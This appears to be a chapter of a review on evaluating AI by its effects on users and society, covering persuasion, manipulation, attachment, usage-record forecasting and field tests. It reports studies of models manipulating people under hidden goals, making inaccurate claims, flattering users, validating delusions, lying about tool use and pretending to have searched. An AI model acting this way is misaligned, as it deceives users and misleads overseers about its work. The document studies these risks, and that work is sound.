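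This is good evidence, from people with real rather than scripted symptoms, that an interview recovers information users would otherwise leave out. But Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list, not what users concluded from it, so their result covers only the first of the two losses in the Oxford trial. The second loss also matters. In that trial, at most about half of the conversations that mentioned a relevant condition led to a correct final answer. By a rough calculation, if a perfect interview had raised mentions from 68.6% to the 94.9% the model scored alone, and users had still chosen as badly, about 48% of their answers would have been correct, which is roughly the most the control group can have scored without any chatbot.

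Agents may reduce both losses. An agent that can open a user's files and run programs doesn't depend on the user to describe what is in them, and it can carry out a solution instead of listing options. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model tested alone can fix 90% of a certain kind of computer fault. In an ordinary chat, the user has to describe the fault, choose among the suggested fixes and apply the right one. If each step preserves 80% of the successes, users will fix 46% of the faults. If the same model works as an agent that finds the cause and applies the fix itself, the user only has to describe the fault, and the figure rises to 72%.

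Delegating to an agent should help most when the necessary information is already on a computer. An agent can't look up how long someone's chest has hurt, for example. The agent in Zhou and colleagues' study did worse with real customers than with most general-purpose simulators, partly because the customers told it less. Delegation also removes the benefit of users catching the model's errors, as some did with Llama in *ChatBench*.

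A measurement of realised capability applies to a particular product as well as a particular model. A developer might greatly increase what users achieve with a year-old model by giving it access to files or a prompt telling it to interview users, while a benchmark of the model alone would give the same score. To find out how much each change contributes, researchers could randomly assign people to an old or a new model and, separately, to an old or a new interface. Comparing the four groups would show whether users gain more from the new model or the new interface, and whether they gain only when they have both.

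## Measuring changes in belief, attachment and behaviour

Someone who gets the right answer from a chatbot may also come away with a new political opinion or a habit of confiding in the chatbot. Researchers study such changes by measuring the user rather than the user's work.

Researchers usually measure changes in belief with an attitude scale. Participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk to a chatbot that argues for it, and rate it again. Ratings can shift just because people have spent ten minutes thinking about the subject, so the control group chats about something neutral. Even with a control group, the average change doesn't show whether people changed sides. A 10-point rise could mean that everyone moved from 45 to 55, or from 20 to 30, which would leave them still opposed.

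Participants give up nothing by changing a rating, and some guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. They are less likely to do so if it means giving up money or time, or sharing their name and email address, so a changed choice is stronger evidence than a changed rating. Researchers can also contact participants again weeks later to see whether the changes have lasted.

### Persuasion and accuracy

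The largest experiments of this kind concern politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants discussed political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. The conversations covered 707 issues in total and lasted nine minutes on average.

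The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinion by 11.8 percentage points compared with the control group. The August 2024 version moved it by 8.6. In a direct comparison, the gap between these two versions was larger than the gain the researchers predicted from training a model with a hundred times as much computing power. Telling a model about the person it was talking to added less than half a point on average. Conversation made a bigger difference. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a chat than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive.

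Models persuaded best when they filled their replies with checkable claims. Those told to argue with facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those simply told to be persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

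The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive models, instructions and training. Opinion would shift by 15.9 points, and each conversation would contain 22.1 claims, 29.7% of them inaccurate. In the average condition, a conversation had 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. A participant would therefore see about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of 0.9.

The false claims themselves may not have made the chatbots more persuasive. One model was no more persuasive when the researchers told it to fabricate information, but this is weak evidence because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Stronger evidence is that, among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive. Still, a company that trains a chatbot to persuade and never checks its accuracy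 will probably make it less truthful.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

None of these experiments included human persuaders, so they could not show whether AI is more persuasive than people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in four experiments with 6,923 participants, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint first posted in June 2026. Participants chatted by text and were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The table shows how far each group of persuaders moved opinion on ten policy issues, compared with a neutral chat.

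| Persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, researched them for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their results improved by about one point, which could be chance.

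Much of the AI's lead came from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The platform also stopped human persuaders from pasting text or typing while they waited for a reply, so a real campaign with prepared answers might do better. The study tested text chat between strangers, and its result may not hold for face-to-face canvassing.

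In the fourth experiment, participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, competed with 18 canvassers from a company that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues therefore describe the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. The difference of 14.7 pence is well established, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.3 to 18.1 pence. The ratio is much less certain, because the interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Participants were also giving away a bonus they had just received, which is easier than setting up a monthly payment.

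In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Among the 2,782 who answered the policy questions, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave this time. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up.

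The follow-up date can change the conclusion. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. If the effect had kept fading at that rate, only about 1% would have been left after five months, but the later study found 14% after five to ten months. The two studies used different models and issues, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the loss comes early and that a small remainder can last. A one-month follow-up alone would make the effect look much more durable than it is. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would keep the effect from fading.

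### When opinions and actions come apart

Donations and opinions may not respond to the same arguments. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured both with 14,779 UK adults in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. AI models urged participants to support one of eight real petitions, on issues such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

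The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Of eight strategies, arguing from facts about the issue changed attitudes the most but increased signing the least, by 16.2 points. An instruction that let the model combine all the strategies increased signing the most, by 23.7 points. The correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on signing was 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. Neither correlation was statistically significant.

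Attitudes and behaviour could still be related. With 15 conditions, an observed correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. All eight strategies also gained similar numbers of signatures, which left little variation for attitudes to predict. But the results are a good reason not to use attitude scales to choose between two chatbots if the concern is what people will do.

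Hackenburg and colleagues found a likely explanation: opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of a group of 100 people support a cause. If a chatbot gets 20 supporters to sign a petition without changing anyone's mind, the group's average on an attitude scale stays the same. If another chatbot raises the 50 opponents' support from 20 to 40 on that scale, the group's average rises by 10 points, but perhaps nobody signs. An evaluator would need to measure both opinions and signatures to detect the influence of both chatbots.

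Behavioural measures have limits too. A signature and a few pence are small commitments, and experiments can't ethically raise the stakes very far. Participants were also paid to sit through the conversation, whereas most people outside a study could close the window.

### Attempts at manipulation and their results

Persuasion with honest evidence may do no harm. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, focuses on manipulation, which it defines as influence that deliberately gets around a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. The study measured separately how often a model tried to manipulate people and how much people changed.

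The study tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants (3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India). They considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. About a third read cards with one-sided information. The others talked to the model, which had a hidden goal, such as steering them towards the riskier of two funds. In about half of these conversations, the model was also instructed to use manipulative tactics. In the rest, it was instructed not to deceive anyone, with no mention of such tactics.

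Afterwards, participants could act on their choice, for example by signing a petition, asking to see an adviser or staking part of their bonus on the investment. The researchers had invented all the charities, funds and supplements, and said so at the end. This let them observe decisions that felt real without anyone taking an ineffective supplement.

How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much people's beliefs or behaviour changed. In the policy conversations, an automated judge checked replies for eight tactics, such as appeals to fear and false promises. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the model was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was not. Yet the two versions had statistically indistinguishable effects on beliefs, petitions and donations. In the investment conversations, the manipulative instructions strengthened more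 people's existing beliefs but did not reverse more beliefs or lead more people to stake their bonus. In the health conversations, they did reverse more beliefs.

Results for individual tactics were also mixed. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change, and maligning other people was associated with more. These are only correlations, since the researchers did not randomly assign the tactics. A model might appeal to fear when someone is already resisting, which would make the tactic look ineffective even if it worked. The randomised comparison between the two sets of instructions is better evidence.

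Without manipulative instructions, the model was less likely than the health cards to strengthen people's beliefs about a supplement. This result is less reassuring than it looks, because the cards were unusually persuasive and any model would look weaker beside them. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the cards may have been so persuasive because they posed as reviews from a focus group. Readers can easily overlook the effect of the comparison material when a result is given as a ratio.

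Google DeepMind included earlier results from this work in the model card for Gemini 3 Pro, which shows that a developer can run such a study around the time of a release. Counting manipulative sentences would take far less work, and it is still useful because an attempt to manipulate someone is objectionable even when it fails. But it cannot replace measuring the effects on the people involved.

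### Four weeks of daily conversation

Attachment to a chatbot takes longer to develop than an opinion. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, followed 981 people who agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or on any subject the participant liked).

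Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot (for example, distress at being without it) and problematic use (compulsive use with bad consequences). In the March 2025 version of the paper, people assigned to either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than people assigned to text. Those assigned to personal conversations were slightly lonelier than those with a free choice of subject, but also less dependent. The differences were small. For instance, loneliness was 0.04 points lower with the neutral voice than with text, on a scale from 1 to 4.

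The results for amount of use were different. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people, and were more dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. Heavy use may not have caused these differences, because the researchers set only a five-minute minimum and did not assign participants to heavy or light use. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result.

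Even the results for the assigned conditions can be misleading, because Fang and colleagues adjusted them for daily use, which itself depended on the condition. Participants averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the expressive voice. Suppose a voice makes people talk for one more minute a day, each extra minute adds 0.1 to their dependence, and the voice has no other effect. The voice then raises dependence by 0.1, but a comparison of people with equal use will show no effect. A developer deciding whether to release a voice feature needs the unadjusted difference, since users will be free to talk for as long as they like.

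Loneliness fell slightly across the trial, but the trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so the season could have been the cause. The first measurement of dependence came after a week of use, so the trial could not detect any attachment that formed in the first few days. Participants used the chatbot for an average of 5.32 minutes a day, barely above the minimum, or about two and a half hours over the four weeks. This makes the trial a weak test of what happens to someone who talks to a companion every evening.

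Researchers could learn more about heavy use by encouraging randomly chosen participants to use the chatbot. Suppose daily reminders raise use from 5 to 9 minutes, and people who get them finish with a dependence score 0.08 higher than people who don't. Each extra minute then adds 0.02 to the score, provided the reminders affect dependence only through use. The same calculation corrects for control participants who secretly use AI. The reminders should go only to people at low risk, and the study would need stopping rules like those in trials with vulnerable users.

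### The case for interactive evaluation

Interactive evaluation follows the exchange between a person and a model over many turns or sessions to look for interaction harms such as dependence. Its advocates criticise ordinary safety tests for three reasons. The tests use static prompts, which miss effects that accumulate. They assume that everyone would ask the same things and react in the same way. They also have weak construct validity for this kind of harm, because finding manipulative language in a reply does not establish that it influenced anyone.

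The manipulation study strongly supports the last criticism. The evidence on the universal user is more mixed. In the comparison with human persuaders, the AI's lead was statistically significant in 45 of 49 subgroups of British participants, so a single average described most of them reasonably well. Differences between countries were larger. Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the other two countries, so a developer that tested only in Britain would have learned little about the results in India.

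To fix these problems, evaluators can build scenarios around what users want and how they use the product. A student who wants help with an essay and a widower who wants company need different tests. Evaluators can also state in advance how they expect a particular behaviour to affect people, then measure both the behaviour and the effect. Finally, they can choose how people take part based on the risk, using controlled studies where possible, records of real conversations for rare or long-term patterns, and simulated users where it would be wrong to expose a real person.

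*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models with 969 opening messages, some written by real ChatGPT users and others adapted from their messages. It checked the replies for behaviour that might encourage unhealthy attachment, such as unsolicited praise or an offer to replace human company. Across all the models, replies flattered the user in 54% of the checks for flattery. The benchmark is more realistic than one built from invented prompts, but it doesn't measure how praise affects users.

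To test how a chatbot affects behaviour after a quarrel, researchers could recruit people who have recently fallen out with a friend and randomly assign them to a chatbot that takes their side or to one that also presents the friend's view. They could get a quick result by asking participants afterwards whether they would be willing to apologise, but it would be better to ask a week later whether they had contacted the friend, who could confirm it.

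### Studies that outlast the model

A serious objection to long studies is that the developer may have replaced the model by the time they end, and the behaviour that matters can change quickly. Huang and colleagues found that xAI's Grok models went from the highest violation rate among the models tested, 67.3%, to the lowest, 13.8%, in 19 months. Researchers who had started a two-year study of attachment to the older model would now be describing a product that behaves very differently from the current one. Behaviour can also change within weeks, as with the update that made GPT-4o more flattering, which OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

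People change more slowly than models do, however, so studies can be designed to learn how people respond to particular behaviours. If researchers randomly vary one behaviour, such as flattery, they can estimate how strongly it affects users. When a new model comes out, they need only measure how often it behaves that way. For example, if constant flattery raises dependence by 0.2 points compared with none, and the effect is proportional to frequency, a new model that flatters users in 30% of its replies would be expected to raise dependence by 0.06 points.

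This shortcut has worked for some behaviours and failed for others. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, the number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues had found a similar but weaker relationship with older models in 2025, so counting claims is a reasonable way to make a first guess at how far a new model will shift opinions. Counting claims would be a poor way to predict petition signing, which did not depend on how much people felt they had learned. Even within a single model, the number of manipulative tactics did not reliably predict their effect. Researchers therefore have to test each link with people before relying on it, and retest it occasionally.

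Researchers can study long-term effects as models change by enrolling a new group every few months with the current model and following each group for a year. If the second group's results after one month resemble the first group's at the same point, the first group's later results become a plausible forecast for the second. If they don't, the researchers know early that the old results no longer apply. This still doesn't give a developer a year of evidence before a release. An experiment on persuasion can be finished in time to affect the release decision, but evidence about attachment that develops slowly will mostly come from people who are already using the product.

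## Learning from records of real use and field tests

Companies that run chatbots have records of what users typed and what the model replied. These records have some advantages over experiments. The users bring their own problems instead of assigned tasks, they haven't volunteered for a study, and there are enough of them to reveal events too rare to show up in an ordinary trial.

Everyone in a chatbot's usage records used the chatbot, so there is no comparison group. Suppose 3% of people who ask a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend later write that they have ended the friendship. Some of them would have ended it anyway, and researchers can't tell from the records how many. Most people never report back, so researchers rarely learn what happened after the chat. One company's records also leave out users of other products, who may differ in age, needs or trust in AI.

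### Forecasting failures before a release

Records of conversations with an old model can help a developer predict how often a new one will misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this. The method, Deployment Simulation, has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
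2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of failure that nobody was tracking.
4. Count each known kind of failure with an automatic grader, and use its rate as the forecast for the new model.
5. After the release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of failure. Eleven were forbidden content, such as harassment or help with violence, and nine were mostly forms of dishonesty or evasion, such as claiming to have finished a task. They made their forecasts for GPT-5.4 without seeing the outcomes, although they revised the forecasts after the model's release. Their forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

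They compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing "challenging prompts", a test built from real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When the rate of a failure changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the six cases that the challenging prompts got wrong concerned extremism, where every model had a failure rate of 0% on the test, so it predicted no direction. In the other 14 cases, where rates changed less, the simulation was right 8 times and the challenging prompts 9 times.

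A developer doesn't know before a release which failures will change a lot. Across all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate on average than assuming each failure would stay as common as with GPT-5.2. The table shows some of the simulation's best and worst forecasts, as failures per 100,000 replies.

| Failure | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
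| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) clearly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misreport its use of tools three times as often. It also predicted a fall in calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search, but the rate tripled. The median error across all forecasts was a factor of 1.5, so misses this large were unusual, but a developer still can't tell in advance which forecasts will be far off.

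To find the cause of the errors, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. Any remaining gap between the simulated and real failure rates came from the test environment, for example from how it imitated the model's tools. If GPT-5.4 failed at different rates on old and new conversations, the conversations themselves had changed. The largest errors came mainly from the environment, and with a perfect environment no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can improve the environment.

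The other problem is harder to fix, because the simulation can't show how people would adapt to the new model. The new model answers a message that someone wrote to the old one, and the user never replies. Suppose 2% of messages are about loneliness and the new model encourages dependence in 1% of its replies to them. The simulation would give an overall rate of 20 per 100,000 replies. If lonely people like the new model so much that the share of messages about loneliness rises to 5%, the actual rate will be 50 per 100,000.

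Comparing old and new conversations can reveal such a shift, but only after the release. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues measured it between one and three weeks after release, too early to detect habits that take months to form. In preliminary experiments, they also simulated several turns and found no meaningful improvement, but a simulated user may not adapt as a person would.

Simulations also can't reliably detect very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, but it would happen about ten times a day in a service with a hundred million daily conversations. Red teaming remains necessary for failures that are rare but severe.

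Deployment Simulation is better than conventional tests at preventing a model from recognising that it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conventional test material. Deployment Simulation is therefore unusually realistic, but it belongs to the capability layer because it measures only the model's replies.

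### Conversations that may weaken users' judgement

Anthropic has used its records to look for effects on users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for any that might give users false beliefs, lead them to hand over moral judgements, or let the AI make decisions that should reflect the users' own values. The paper calls this risk "disempowerment potential", because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values or what they did later.

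The team used Clio, an Anthropic tool that lets researchers study patterns in conversations without reading individual chats. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first discarded largely irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential for each kind of disempowerment in the remaining conversations, from "none" to "severe". If the potential was at least moderate, it also checked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user regretting a message the AI had written. Finally, language models grouped similar cases and summarised each group.

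| What the classifier found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | about 0.3% |

The risk varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of use. A company whose customers are mainly programmers could therefore report a low average rate even if its chatbot gave bad personal advice.

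In one group of summarized conversations, the AI wrote romantic messages word for word and advised how many hours to wait before sending them, and users asked it for the next line. In another, it agreed with users who suspected that relatives or government agencies were spying on them. Users usually asked for this validation, and the AI more often agreed with an existing belief than invented a new one.

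All these rates depend on the AI classifiers. Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A classifier that rated every moderate case as severe could still meet it, and would greatly inflate the severe rate if moderate cases were much more common than severe ones. The first filter also missed slightly more than a tenth of the relevant conversations. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the figures as precise.

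They think the rates of actual harm are probably lower bounds, because many people never notice the harm or don't return to the chat to mention it. But classification errors could make the rates too high. A model reading one transcript may not be able to tell a belief that the chatbot encouraged from one the user would have held anyway. A randomised trial could separate the two by giving some users a version of the chatbot that questions doubtful claims, then comparing their beliefs with those of the other users.

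Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share of thumbs up was higher than average in conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, and in those where users appeared to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average only where there were signs, often including expressions of regret, that users had acted or made judgements against their own values. Satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of this harm, because users who don't realise they have been misled have no reason to complain.

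The ratings don't prove that people prefer to be disempowered. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody rated a version in which the AI was less agreeable. The sample also contains only people who chose to give feedback, which makes it hard to tell why disempowerment potential became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Possible causes include changes in the models, in who gave ratings, and in how willing those people were to discuss their problems.

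### Watching people use a system

In a field test, evaluators arrange to observe people using a system under realistic conditions. Unlike researchers who have only chat records, they can ask participants what they were trying to do and contact them again later. The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme, launched in 2024 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), combines field testing with model testing and red teaming.

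For a homework chatbot, model testing could check whether its explanations are correct. Red teamers could try to make it write a whole essay despite instructions to give only hints. A field test could show whether ordinary pupils try to get whole essays from it, and whether they read the explanations or just copy the last line. Using all three methods helps evaluators distinguish a weakness that only a determined tester finds from one that affects everyday use.

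In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) want to make field tests large enough to compare products and organisations. They argue that someone choosing an AI system for a workplace must rely on benchmark scores that ignore users or on small pilots that are hard to compare. Their proposed solution is the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University. It would recruit large remote panels to carry out realistic tasks with commercial AI systems, using proxy tasks for dangerous subjects. Panel members would describe how they used, adapted or abandoned each tool. FRAME would then publish regular indicators of how useful the systems were and how much extra work they caused.

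*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2026) describes how to decide what such a test should measure. It divides the work into six stages and uses a school as an example. Staff and families first say what worries them, perhaps that teachers and pupils will defer to a chatbot. The evaluators turn this worry into something observable, such as whether people still review the chatbot's content before using it, and plan how to record it. They then run the test, analyse the results, report them to the school and keep monitoring for changes. Starting with the worry should improve construct validity, because evaluators are less likely to settle for whatever data they already have.

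FRAME's white paper describes a plan and doesn't show that the panels work. Remote panels could have the same biases as other online samples. A paid participant with an hour to spare may also check an answer that a nurse at the end of a shift would accept without checking. Sponsoring organisations would support the tests, and their support could influence which products and questions FRAME studies. To show whether an AI tool saves time, FRAME would have to randomly assign some panel members to work without it.

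### How the product changes the result

A field test usually examines a finished product, while benchmarks often test the model through an API, the connection that lets other software send it requests. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) compared the ChatGPT website with the API, using GPT-5.3 Instant. The researchers asked 401 questions through each, with and without web search. The questions came from BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, and SafetyBench, which covers several kinds of safety problem. They asked each question three times in each of the four conditions, collecting 4,812 responses within a week.

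| Share of answers that were correct | API, no search | Website, no search | API, with search | Website, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 81.9% | 79.1% | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench | 88.5% | 85.9% | 80.6% | 84.4% |

Web search lowered accuracy in every comparison. On SafetyBench, the API was more accurate than the website without search but less accurate with it, because search lowered the API's accuracy by about eight percentage points and the website's by only 1.5. An evaluator who tested only the API would therefore have overestimated the website's accuracy without search and underestimated it with search. On BBQ, the differences between the API and the website could be due to chance.

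Some of the variation was random. In the least consistent condition, the model gave different answers to 21% of the questions when asked each one three times. On SafetyBench with search, the API and the website disagreed in 11.3% of paired answers, but two API answers to the same question also disagreed in 8.7% of pairs. Evaluators who ask each question only once could easily mistake this randomness for an effect of the product.

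The sources differed more than the answers did. On average, only 4% of the web pages cited for a question appeared in both the website's and the API's answers. A benchmark that scores only the chosen option would not detect this difference, which matters to anyone who follows the links to check a medical or legal claim.

The audit covered one model from one company, and the researchers used ChatGPT without logging in. Many people use it with an account and hold long conversations, so they may see different results. The researchers did not measure users, so the audit is a test at the capability layer, though it tested the product people use.

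### Who can see the records

Outside researchers can audit a public website, but they can't draw a representative sample of what its users ask, because only the company has the records. The company's own sample may also be incomplete. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files. If people choose temporary chats for their most sensitive questions, the study may miss some of the most important conversations.

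A public dataset can partly replace private records. WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who got free access in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Williams and colleagues had newer models write replies in 100,000 of these conversations and used the replies to forecast failure rates. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. When used to predict which of two models would have a given failure less often, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

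Outsiders can use WildChat to get a rough idea of which failures are common, and they can run the same conversations through models from several companies. Forecasts from WildChat may be less accurate for other companies' models than for OpenAI's, because all its users were talking to ChatGPT. The conversations are also too old to show how people use current agents.

Anthropic's study is only partly reproducible. Sharma and colleagues published their classification prompts, so another company could apply the same definitions to its own users' conversations, and outside researchers could apply them to donated ones. But nobody outside Anthropic can check the 0.076% figure against the 1.5 million conversations it came from.

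OpenAI registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts publicly, so anyone can check whether the published forecasts match the registered ones. But outsiders have to trust OpenAI's own measurements of the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, the team found that it had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. The simulation had scored slightly better on average than the assumption that nothing would change, but with the corrected figure it scored slightly worse. Although the team disclosed the mistake, anyone without access to the records would have struggled to find it.

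Companies could let an independent auditor run the registered graders on a random sample of conversations inside their own systems and publish only the totals. This would verify the rates while protecting users' privacy. To learn what happened after the chats, the auditor could also invite a random sample of users to take a survey a few weeks later. With the users' consent, the auditor could link their answers to their conversations.

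## Estimating effects on society

Evaluation at the systemic impact layer tries to measure effects that even a company's complete chat records would not show, such as those on people who never used its chatbot. For example, a graduate may miss out on a job because an employer gave the work to an AI system.

### Small effects and shared losses

Some effects are too small for an ordinary study to detect but matter when they reach a whole population. Suppose a chatbot raises support for a proposal from 50% to 50.5%. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, a trial would need about 157,000 people per group to detect the increase. In a population of 100 million, the same increase would be 500,000 people, enough to decide a close referendum.

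That multiplication assumes that one person's use doesn't change the result for anyone else. The assumption fails when people depend on something they share, because each user can then gain while the group loses. *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an example from an experiment in which only some writers could get story ideas from a language model. On average, readers rated the stories written with AI ideas more highly, but those stories were more alike. Scoring each story separately could not have revealed the similarity. The experiment doesn't show how much variety literature would lose, since writers elsewhere choose their own topics, models and prompts.

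Open-source software, which anyone may use and modify, could suffer a similar loss. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) cites an estimate by Daniotti and colleagues, based on 170,000 developers, that AI wrote 29–30% of US contributors' Python functions by the end of 2024. They also link AI adoption to a 3.6% rise in code contributions. But *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* argues that developers who rely on AI have less direct contact with the projects whose code they use, and many projects depend on that contact for their income or reputation.

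A randomised trial could miss a loss that falls equally on people who use AI and people who don't. Suppose 1,000 developers depend on one free library. Using AI saves a developer 10 hours a year, but each developer who switches to AI gives the library's maintainers less support, so all 1,000 developers lose 0.02 hours each. If 500 switch, everyone loses 10 hours. The developers who use AI gain no time overall, and the others are 10 hours worse off. Researchers comparing the two groups in a trial would conclude that AI saves 10 hours, because the shared loss cancels out. To find the loss, they would have to compare whole communities that use AI with communities that don't.

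### Choosing an indicator and a comparison

Researchers first choose an indicator, a quantity they can track over time, and a poor choice can hide the effect. For example, if employers respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners, layoffs won't rise. Ratios are easy to misread. Junior workers' share of new jobs can fall because employers hire fewer juniors or because they hire more senior staff. Companies often estimate the returns on AI by surveying executives, but Schwartz and colleagues warn that the answers may reflect expectations and corporate messaging more than real changes in the work.

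Researchers then need a comparison for the indicator, because most social trends would have changed somewhat without AI. Difference-in-differences compares the change in a group that received a technology with the change over the same period in a group that didn't. For example, if a country gives a tutoring chatbot to its northern schools in 2026 and to its southern schools a year later, researchers could compare how the share of pupils who join study groups changes in each region before the southern schools get the chatbot.

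| Schools | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, with the chatbot | 40% | 34% | −6 points |
| South, without it | 30% | 28% | −2 points |

The estimated effect is

(34 − 40) − (28 − 30) = −4 percentage points.

The north and south can start at different levels, but the method assumes that without the chatbot they would have changed by the same amount. Researchers can't observe that directly, so they check whether the two changed by similar amounts in earlier years. If study groups in the north had already been shrinking by 3 points a year and those in the south by 2, the better estimate of the chatbot's effect would be −3.

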